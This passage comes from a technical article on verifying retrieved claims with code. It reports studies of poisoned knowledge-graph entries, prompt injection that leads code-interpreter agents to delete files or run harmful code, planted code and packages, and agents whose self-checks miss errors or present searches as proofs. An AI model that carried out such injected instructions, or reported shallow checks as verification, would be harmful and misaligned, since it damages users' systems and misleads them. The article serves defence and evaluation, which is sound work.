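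In another scenario, the attacker only edited an existing function's entry to make it appear safe and reviewed. Three models accepted the edit in 96.6% to 100% of trials, even when they could compare the entry before and after the change, because they treated it as a normal update. Companies also revise their sales figures, so access to an earlier version of a page would probably not lead a model to flag a false figure either.

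A second source helped much more. The researchers gave three models another tool, which searched the source code and reported that the cleaning function didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then never simply accepted the graph's claim, and GPT-5-mini did so in two of eight valid trials. The result is encouraging but not precise, with at most ten trials per model and a very clear contradiction. A source that merely failed to mention the function had less effect. When the project's work records didn't mention it, the agent explained that not all code changes are tracked there and kept its conclusion. For a sales figure, the second source should therefore be one that has to contain the true value, such as the annual report, because a news search that finds nothing is a weak test.

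An attacker could also plant the missing function in the source code. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out that this requires access to a second system, where other people usually review changes. Instructions in the system prompt to verify every tool response had no measurable effect.

### A program that answers a different question

Suppose a retrieved page gives the true sales figures and puts growth at "15% a year". A program that calculates the simple average of the yearly growth rates instead of the compound rate returns exactly 15.0%, so the check passes. The compound rate is about one point lower. Over ten years, sales starting at 4.0 million would reach 16.2 million at 15%, but 14.9 million at the compound rate. More precise inputs wouldn't fix the error, because the program never calculates the compound rate.

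The same two sales figures can support several other answers. The additional facts in this table are invented.

| What "growth a year" means | Additional fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compound rate | None | 14.0% |
| Total growth divided by two | None | 15.0% |
| Compound rate after inflation | Prices rose by 5% a year | 8.6% |
| Compound rate without acquired firms | A firm bought in between contributed 0.6 of the 5.2 million | 7.2% |
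| Compound rate over the actual period | The second figure covers a year that ended six months later | 11.1% |

A program can be correct for its own reading of a claim when the page means something else. If the page claims growth of 14% a year "in real terms", meaning after inflation, a program that leaves out inflation will confirm that figure, although the right one is 8.6%. The output doesn't reveal the omission. Testing the program on an obvious case, where sales double each year, doesn't reveal it either, because the program correctly returns 100%. That test can find mistakes in a formula but doesn't show whether the formula matches the claim.

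**Unit errors** are the easiest of these problems to catch automatically. If a company's market share rises from 20% to 25%, it has grown by 5 percentage points, or by 25%. A program that subtracts the two numbers will confirm a page's false claim that the share "grew by 5%". If every number is stored with its unit, the software can reject calculations that divide dollars by euros or compare percentage points with percentages. The model still has to copy each unit correctly, often from a table heading far from the number.

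"Sales in 2025" can mean sales in the calendar year or in a financial year that ended in June. A check should record the first and last day that each figure covers and use the program to calculate the interval from those dates, instead of taking "two years" from the text.

Definitions are harder to check because two figures can share a unit and a period and still measure different things. "Sales" may or may not include returned goods, sales tax or a newly acquired firm. A program can't detect the difference from the numbers, so the record of the check should quote the definition from each source. If a source gives none, the verdict depends on an assumption, which the answer has to mention.

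One safeguard that takes little extra work is to translate the program back into words. In a separate request, a model is given the code and the labels of its inputs, but not the retrieved page, and describes what the program calculates. If the description is "average yearly growth in sales, without adjustment for inflation" and the claim is about growth in real terms, a second model or a person can spot the mismatch more easily than a missing line of code. Nobody seems to have measured how many misreadings of retrieved text this would catch.

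### Examples in place of a proof

A program can also answer the right question for too few cases. If a page claims that a company's sales have risen every quarter since it was founded, data for the last eight quarters can refute the claim but can't confirm it. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) describes a similar weakness in mathematics, called tool-induced myopia, in which a model with a code interpreter narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute and presents a search as if it were a proof. The paper collects 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient, and tests seven models on 1,000 of them with and without an interpreter.

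One problem asks for all sets of six consecutive positive whole numbers that can be divided into three pairs, so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash found one set by algebra, since 6·9 + 7·8 = 10·11. It then ran a script over many starting numbers and found two more:

1·2 + 3·6 = 4·5

2·5 + 3·6 = 4·7

The model concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". These are in fact the only solutions, but the script had tested starting numbers only up to a limit.

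The missing argument is short. Call the smallest number n. The sum of two products is smallest when it uses the four smallest numbers and pairs the lowest with the highest:

n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2

The third product is at most

(n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20

Subtracting the second from the first gives n² − 3n − 18 = (n − 6)(n + 3), which is positive whenever n is greater than 6. For those sets, the sum of the two products is always too large. A program therefore only has to search the six sets that start at 1 through 6, and with this argument the same script completes a proof. Gemini had come close, because it solved n² − 3n − 18 = 0 to find its first set.

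Scoring only the final answer would miss gaps in the reasoning. The interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.6% to 43.3%, with the largest gain, 19.3 points, for o4-mini. But among correctly solved problems, all seven models left out a larger share of the reference solution's steps when they had the interpreter (48.8% on average, against 45.9% without it). GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the reasoning without the interpreter for five of the seven models.

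The paper's summary overstates the contrast. It pairs the 19.3-point gain with the finding that models without tools won comparisons of reasoning up to 41.5% more often, but the two figures come from different models. For o4-mini, the judge slightly preferred the solutions with the interpreter. The 41.5% comes from GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell by 1.3 points with the tool. Claude Opus 4 gained 12.5 points, and the judge preferred its solutions with the tool 58.6% of the time. The increase in missing steps is better supported, though it averages only about three points, and a valid solution can differ from the reference.

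Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also used automatic measures to pick out the ten most suspicious correct solutions from each model, then inspected them and found the weakness in 54.3%. The rate among ordinary solutions is presumably much lower.

An instruction to treat code results only as hints improved GPT-4.1's reasoning but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training it on pairs of better and worse solutions improved its reasoning further, and accuracy was 27.6%. A simpler precaution for retrieved claims is to have the software record which cases the program covered and to limit the answer to those cases, such as "Sales rose in each of the last eight quarters."

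### When the same model writes the reading and the check

A person or model has to interpret a claim before a program can test it. If one model interprets the claim and then writes the program, any misreading carries over into the program. Suppose a model misreads one claim in 20. If a second reader had the same error rate but made independent mistakes, both would misread the same claim only once in 400. If the model reuses its own reading, the check catches none of these misreadings. For two requests to the same model, or to two similar models, the rate of shared misreadings will fall between 1 in 400 and 1 in 20.

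*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents check their own work, though on computer tasks instead of retrieved claims. Ten models worked on 89 command-line tasks, such as repairing a program or completing a proof. For each run, the researchers identified the first complete solution, restored the environment to that point and graded the solution with the benchmark's own tests, so they could compare the grade with the outcome of the agent's check.

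| Measure | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checks its first complete solution | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| The check finds an error if the solution is wrong | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| The check finds no error if the solution is right | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| The solution is right if the check finds no error | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| The agent repairs an error that it found | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

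These agents rarely skipped a check, unlike the models in the earlier experiments with optional reviewers. But their checks missed almost four in ten wrong solutions. The checks still helped somewhat, since accuracy rose from 31.9% for the first solutions to 57.3% at the end of the runs.

A pass was right only half of the time partly because the tasks were hard, and two thirds of the first solutions were wrong. A pass was still informative, since a right solution was about 2.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one (0.903 / 0.386). If 95% of the solutions had been right to begin with, about 98% of those that passed the same checks would have been right. About 2.2% would have been wrong, compared with 0.5% for a check with d = 0.9. Developers who quote the reliability of a pass should therefore also give the share of claims that were right before the check.

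A stronger model doesn't necessarily catch a larger share of its own errors. GPT-5.5 found 49.6% of its errors, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B found 69.8%. Solutions that passed GPT-5.5's check were still more likely to be correct (64.2% against 29.8%), because its first solutions were right four times as often. GPT-5.5's errors were probably harder to spot, so the comparison doesn't show that it writes worse tests.

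The study doesn't separate shared misreadings from tests that were too narrow. Language models labelled the runs, and on 20 runs with human labels, the best model got all its labels right in 87% of cases. The figures are therefore a rough guide to how much a self-check can miss, and they don't measure how often a model repeats its own misreading of a web page.

Training can make an agent better at checking and repairing its first solution. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the small model only on the stronger model's part. This raised the success rates of three Qwen models by 9.7 to 16.9 points. Training them on the stronger model's complete runs helped less, presumably because those runs included no examples of fixing the kinds of mistakes the small models make.

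A developer can also have something other than the model do part of the check. In one run from the study, an agent wrote a proof that n + m = m + n. The proof assistant rejected it and reported the faulty line, and the agent corrected the proof. The proof assistant could catch the error because its rules weren't written by the agent. For growth rates, a developer can write and test one function and let the model supply only the inputs. The model may still choose the wrong function, which is a reason to have a different model or a person confirm the choice when the stakes are high.

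### Checks that cannot fail

Some checks pass whatever the claim is. One example is working backwards from 24% to a starting figure and then using that figure to "confirm" the 24%. Small programming mistakes can have the same effect. The program for the sales page compares two ranges and prints `True` if it refutes the claim. If a sales figure is missing and stored as NaN ("not a number"), both comparisons are false in Python, so the program prints `False`, as it would for a claim that fits. Python's `all()` also returns `True` for an empty list, so a program that tests every row of a table will pass if it fails to find any rows. The code should stop with an error unless it has found finite numbers and at least one row.

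Agreement between two methods may also confirm nothing, because both may have been given the answer. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*, describe such a case in software that locates faults in an automated decision system (not a language model). They planted faults and compared two methods of finding the faulty components. The methods gave identical answers in all 12 cases and were right in nine. An audit showed that the evidence given to both methods already identified the faulty components, because some of the test conditions had been written about those components. Removing the most obvious hints changed little, since other tests altered one component at a time and so also pointed to it. In the nine cases they examined for this, the evidence left neither method any real choice of answer.

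Two programs for the sales page could agree for the same reason, if both requests to write them contained the page's "24%".

The best protection is to run the check on a claim that is certainly false. If the program still passes after someone replaces 24% with 40%, it isn't testing the claim. This takes one more run and would expose the backwards calculation, the NaN and the empty table, but not false inputs. On the altered page with 6.15 million, for example, the check correctly rejects 40% but also rejects the true rate of 14%.

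A check that flags every entry is just as uninformative. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked models to review their conclusions critically and consider whether any data might be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then raised doubts about every false graph entry and every genuine one. GPT-5-mini did so for 96.7% of each group, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 73.3%. Asking whether an attacker could have inserted a particular entry exposed 96.7% to 100% of the false ones when they came through a tool, but somebody has to know which entry to ask about. A developer would also need to test that question on genuine entries before relying on it.

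### Claims that no check reaches

Calculation cannot test some claims, because the available inputs would give the same result whether the claim was true or false. A page may state that the founder named the company after her grandmother, which rests on somebody's word. It may predict that sales will double by 2030, and a program can calculate the growth this would require but not whether it will happen. A program also cannot confirm that growth was "impressive", because the word has no agreed threshold. Even sales figures cannot be tested this way if the company is private and publishes no accounts.

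Zhu and Chang argue that "not testable here" should be a normal result, separate from pass and fail. Their revised software gives a verdict on a component only if the system used that component often enough to leave evidence. It returned no verdict for 18 of 72 combinations of component and operating conditions, because 17 failed this requirement at the first stage and one more at the second. A system that checks retrieved claims should also withhold a verdict on claims it can't test, and count them separately. Otherwise, it could test a tenth of its claims and report a pass rate of 98%, which most readers would assume covered all of them.

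The answer should attribute the claim to its source and state how far any check went. For the page with the 6.15 million figure, it could read, "The page reports growth of 24% a year. This matches its own sales figures, but no other source confirms them." For the claim about the founder's grandmother, "according to the company's website" is enough. If a definition is missing, the answer should name the assumption, for example that the sales figures include acquired firms. It should also specify what was verified, because a reader who sees "verified" beside the growth rate will assume that it covers the sales figures as well as the arithmetic.

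## Running the code safely when the text is untrusted

When a page misleads a model that can only write text, the user gets a wrong answer. If the model can also run code, the same page may lead it to delete files, leak private data or use up a server's memory. In the decision rule, running a check cost two cents. If one run in 10,000 caused $50,000 of damage, that would add an average of $5 to the cost of each check, about two thirds of what the check saved in the worked example.

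A retrieved page can get a model to run untrusted code simply by offering a script that supposedly confirms the page's figures. A model checking a claim about sales, such as "24% a year", may run the script. The script could print 24% whatever the sales were, and it could also do something harmful first.

### How often interpreters carry out attacks

*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) measured how often an attacker can get a code-interpreter agent to do something harmful. It compared OpenInterpreter, which gives the model direct, unfiltered access to the computer's command line, with OpenCodeInterpreter, which scans each program for forbidden commands, runs it in a sandbox and cleans the output. Six models faced four kinds of attack in 25 scenarios, which ranged from deleting files to listing the contents of a folder. With three wordings of each attack, this came to 57,000 tests.

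All tests ran in isolated containers. After each one, a program inspected the files and running processes, because a model may write that it refuses and still run the code. An attack counted as successful only if this inspection confirmed the intended effect. The table shows the success rates for attacks worded in ordinary language. GPT-3.5 was the only model tested with both designs.

| Attack | GPT-3.5, OpenInterpreter | GPT-3.5, OpenCodeInterpreter | Average of all seven combinations |
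|---|---|---|---|
| Forged conversation history | 87.1% | 66.9% | 73.3% |
| Tampered tool return or code | 69.6% | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| Harmful request from the user | 67.5% | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Hidden trigger in the system prompt | 28.5% | 38.0% | 20.3% |
| All four | 63.2% | 60.0% | 56.3% |

The second row is the closest to a planted web page, but its two GPT-3.5 figures measure different things. On OpenCodeInterpreter, the researchers replaced the model's program with a harmful one. The model could not refuse, so the 72.4% measures how much the scanner and sandbox let through. On OpenInterpreter, they put the harmful content into the tool return, and the model had to write the code itself. The attack succeeded in 58.3% of cases with GPT-5-mini, the newest model in the study, and in nearly 70% with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Current models may do better, and many of the successful attacks were mild,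 but the rates are far too high for a developer to rely on the model to refuse.

Filtering pages for suspicious code wouldn't be enough either. Attacks that described a program step by step in words succeeded in 62.5% of cases, compared with 48.4% for attacks that contained the code itself. Ba and colleagues recommend that software mark everything a tool returns as untrusted and require an explicit cleaning step, such as human approval, before any of it becomes executable code.

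### From the page to the program

Several safeguards can put this into practice, roughly in the order in which a check meets them.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program afresh | Rigged or harmful code from the page runs | The page influences the new program |
| Pass retrieved values as typed data | Text from the page becomes part of the program | The values are false |
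| Use an expression evaluator for arithmetic | The program does anything except calculate | The evaluator accepts more than arithmetic |
| Run other code in a restricted sandbox | The program damages other systems, leaks data or never stops | The sandbox has a gap |
| Fix the allowed packages | The program loads an attacker's package | An allowed package has a flaw |
| Treat the output as untrusted text | A command from the page reaches the model as a trusted result | The model believes a false number |

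The model should write the program from the question and the inputs, even if the page offers a ready-made one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a strict version, in which the model finishes the program first and the software then runs it on the untrusted data. The data can't change the program's steps but can change its output. For instance, text planted in a calendar could alter the content of an email that the program sends.

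New code may be unsafe if the model saw code from the web while writing it. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) added 85 faulty code examples to a collection of about 12,000. The three models tested reproduced the planted weakness in 80% to 93% of cases, and in 40% to 71% when a defence added security advice to the prompt. The examples closely matched the programming tasks in the test, so these rates don't apply to a one-line growth formula, but they show that code in the context can strongly influence the code a model writes. Sending a fresh request without the page, which already hides the claimed answer from the model, also prevents code on the page from influencing the new code.

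**Typed data** keeps untrusted text out of the program. If the software expects a sales figure but pastes in whatever it finds on the page, any text there becomes part of the code. If it accepts only a number, a sentence or a command causes an error. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) base a defence on this in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. One model reads the untrusted text but can't act. It can pass only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to a second model, which acts. In their shopping agent, the first model reduces the text of each product review to two whole numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. With this defence, injection attacks stopped succeeding in all three applications they built.

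This works because a single number can't express an instruction. A long list of numbers could encode one, so Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists. They state that the method doesn't protect against false values, and a planted review can still receive a 10 for support. On the sales page, the reading model would return 4.0, 5.2 and 2, plus "million" from a list of permitted units, but it could also return a false 6.15. The software should also check that each value is within an acceptable range, because Python accepts "nan" and "inf" as decimal numbers, and a period of zero years would stop the program.

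For arithmetic, an **expression evaluator** is safer than an interpreter because it only calculates the value of a formula and has no commands for opening files or contacting other computers. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the public register of software flaws, records a flaw in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications with language models. LangChain's component for mathematics passed code to Python's `exec` command, which runs any program, so a prompt injection could run arbitrary code.

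A later version used numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631*, numexpr passed its input to Python's `eval`, which can run arbitrary code, so the component was vulnerable again. The fix, released in numexpr 2.8.5 according to Miggo's *CVE-2023-39631*, rejects input that contains certain dangerous characters. It is safer to list the permitted operations and reject everything else, because a list of forbidden characters protects only against the attacks its author thought of.

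### What the sandbox should lack

Some checks, such as counting the rows in a file, need more than arithmetic. The code for each check should run in a sandbox that contains only what that check needs.

Without a network connection, a harmful program can't send data out or download more code. Programs that run checks rarely need one, because software outside the sandbox can fetch the company's report and place the file inside.

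Without **credentials**, such as passwords and access tokens, the program can't act in the user's name. If it needs some access, a second program outside the sandbox can hold the real credential. InfoQ (2025) describes how the web version of Claude Code does this. The sandbox contains only a limited credential, and a proxy outside it checks each request, for example to confirm that the request changes only the permitted branch of a code repository. The proxy then attaches the real token and forwards the request.

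If files don't persist between tasks, one task can't affect the next. The sandbox described in Anthropic's *Code execution tool* has no internet access, but a developer can reuse a container for up to 30 days, and in newer versions the program's variables can persist too. Reusing a container is convenient for a long analysis, but a page retrieved on Monday could leave behind a changed file that makes a check pass on Friday. Starting each check in a new container prevents this.

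**Time and memory limits** stop programs that would run forever or use up the machine's memory. A model is unlikely to enforce these limits itself. In *Running in CIRCLE*, Chua (2025) gave seven OpenAI and Google models 1,260 prompts for programs that consume a lot of processor time, memory or disk space, and the models refused only 0.5% to 7.1% of them. o4-mini refused the most often but also completed the most, at 70.2%. Refusing would not always have been right, since most prompts gave a plausible reason and the loads stayed within typical limits. But software can stop a program after two seconds without judging the reason, and calculating a growth rate takes a tiny fraction of that time.

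A sandbox can also have gaps that its operator doesn't know about. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's supposedly isolated environment for running code had a hidden connection to the internet, which could have leaked users' messages and uploaded files. OpenAI fixed the problem on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it. To limit what a leak could expose, developers should also keep private data out of the sandbox unless the check needs it.

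### Packages and output

Python programs often load packages that other people have written, though the growth check doesn't need any. Ye, Su and Qian (2025) found in *ImportSnare* that planted documentation can lead models to recommend a harmful package, with success rates above 50% for some popular libraries. A fixed list of packages, installed in advance, prevents the program from loading any others, and without a network connection it can't download them either. Anthropic's sandbox works this way.

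The program's output needs the same caution as the page, because it can contain text from the page. A program that prints a cell from a downloaded spreadsheet will print whatever somebody typed there. When Python fails to convert a piece of text into a number, its error message quotes that text, so a command in place of a sales figure can reach the model in the error message. This is risky because models tend to trust program output. The software can avoid the problem by accepting only a number from the program and replacing every error message with a fixed code.

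### Checking authority before an action

A sandboxed check changes nothing outside the sandbox, but the system may act on the result. For example, if the system corrects a sales database after a check, the retrieved page's text may influence which record the system changes or whether it seems to have permission to make the change.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, proposes a gate that software applies just before such an action. The model may read anything and propose any action, but the gate asks three things of each proposal:

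1. Did every protected field, such as the tool, the target and the approval status, get its value from a source with authority over that field?
2. If the action contains code or anything else that the receiving system will interpret, has trusted software approved its exact effect?
3. Does the system have permission to take this action now, and has it not used that permission already?

Untrusted text can fill a protected field only through a typed release, which is a value that trusted software has validated for that specific field. For example, the 5.2 on a page could fill the final sales field, but the word "approved" on the same page could not fill the approval field. All three answers must refer to the same action, so the gate rejects code that was changed after approval.

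The second question matters because no simple type makes a program safe. For a change to a code repository, the approved effect is the exact set of file changes. For a shell command, it covers the arguments and how the command may use files, processes and the network.

In a test with 400 tasks in code repositories, agents behind the gate completed 231 (58%) safely, and no unauthorised action got through. In another 73 cases the software couldn't parse the model's proposal, in 61 the code had no approval for its effect, and in 35 the approved action ran but didn't complete the task. "Unauthorised" means without the authority that the policy requires, which is what the gate enforces, so zero is the expected result when the gate works as designed. The study doesn't establish how many of the failures the gate caused and how many would have happened without it.

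In 192 test cases, a simple check that the model's output had the correct format never prevented unauthorised execution, whereas the full gate always did. A value can have the right type and still come from someone who had no right to set it. Explaining the policy in the prompt helped only partly. When attack cases offered four openly available models an unauthorised choice, they took it 196 times out of 300 without the explanation and 67 times with it.

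The guarantee depends on trusted software, a correct policy and there being no way around the gate. A correct policy is hard to write. The first audit of the rules for 24 kinds of action found 18 problems, including content that could change a system's behaviour but wasn't labelled as such. A developer doesn't need such a gate for a growth rate that only appears in an answer. It becomes useful once the system sends emails, changes records or spends money based on a retrieved claim.

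### One growth rate in an evaluator and an interpreter

The sales check can run either way. This small evaluator lets the model choose the formula but accepts only numbers and five operations:

```python
import ast
import operator as op

ALLOWED = {ast.Add: op.add, ast.Sub: op.sub, ast.Mult: op.mul,
           ast.Div: op.truediv, ast.Pow: op.pow}

def value(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
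        return float(node.value)
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in ALLOWED:
        return ALLOWED[type(node.op)](value(node.left), value(node.right))
    raise ValueError("not allowed")

tree = ast.parse("(5.2 / 4.0) ** (1 / 2) - 1", mode="eval")
print(round(value(tree.body), 4))
```

The `ast.parse` command splits the formula into its parts without running it. The function then works through the parts and stops at anything that isn't on the list, such as a name or a call to another function. For the sales figures it prints 0.1402.

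Converting every number to a decimal prevents one way of exhausting the machine. With whole numbers, Python would try to compute all of the roughly 370 million digits of 9 ** 9 ** 9. With decimals, it stops at once with an overflow error. Developers should also limit the length of the formula, because a very long or deeply nested one can crash the parser. They should reject any result that isn't a finite real number.

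A full interpreter returns the same 14.0% for the same formula, but the two options differ in what else they allow.

| | Evaluator | Full interpreter in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Range that allows for rounding | Yes, with two formulas | Yes |
| Adding up monthly sales from a file | Only if the software supplies the figures | Yes |
| Effect of a false sales figure | A wrong growth rate | A wrong growth rate |
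| Effect of harmful code | An error message | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What an attack could expose | Only the numbers in the formula, unless the evaluator has a flaw | Every file and credential in the sandbox |

This check doesn't need the interpreter's extra abilities, and they add risk. The evaluator is the better choice as long as the page or the annual report states both sales figures.

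If the company publishes only a spreadsheet of monthly sales, a developer can use both the sandbox and the evaluator. The software downloads the file into a new sandbox, where a program adds up the monthly sales and returns two totals. The evaluator then uses them to calculate the growth rate. If the sandbox has a flaw, an attacker can get only a spreadsheet that the company has already published.
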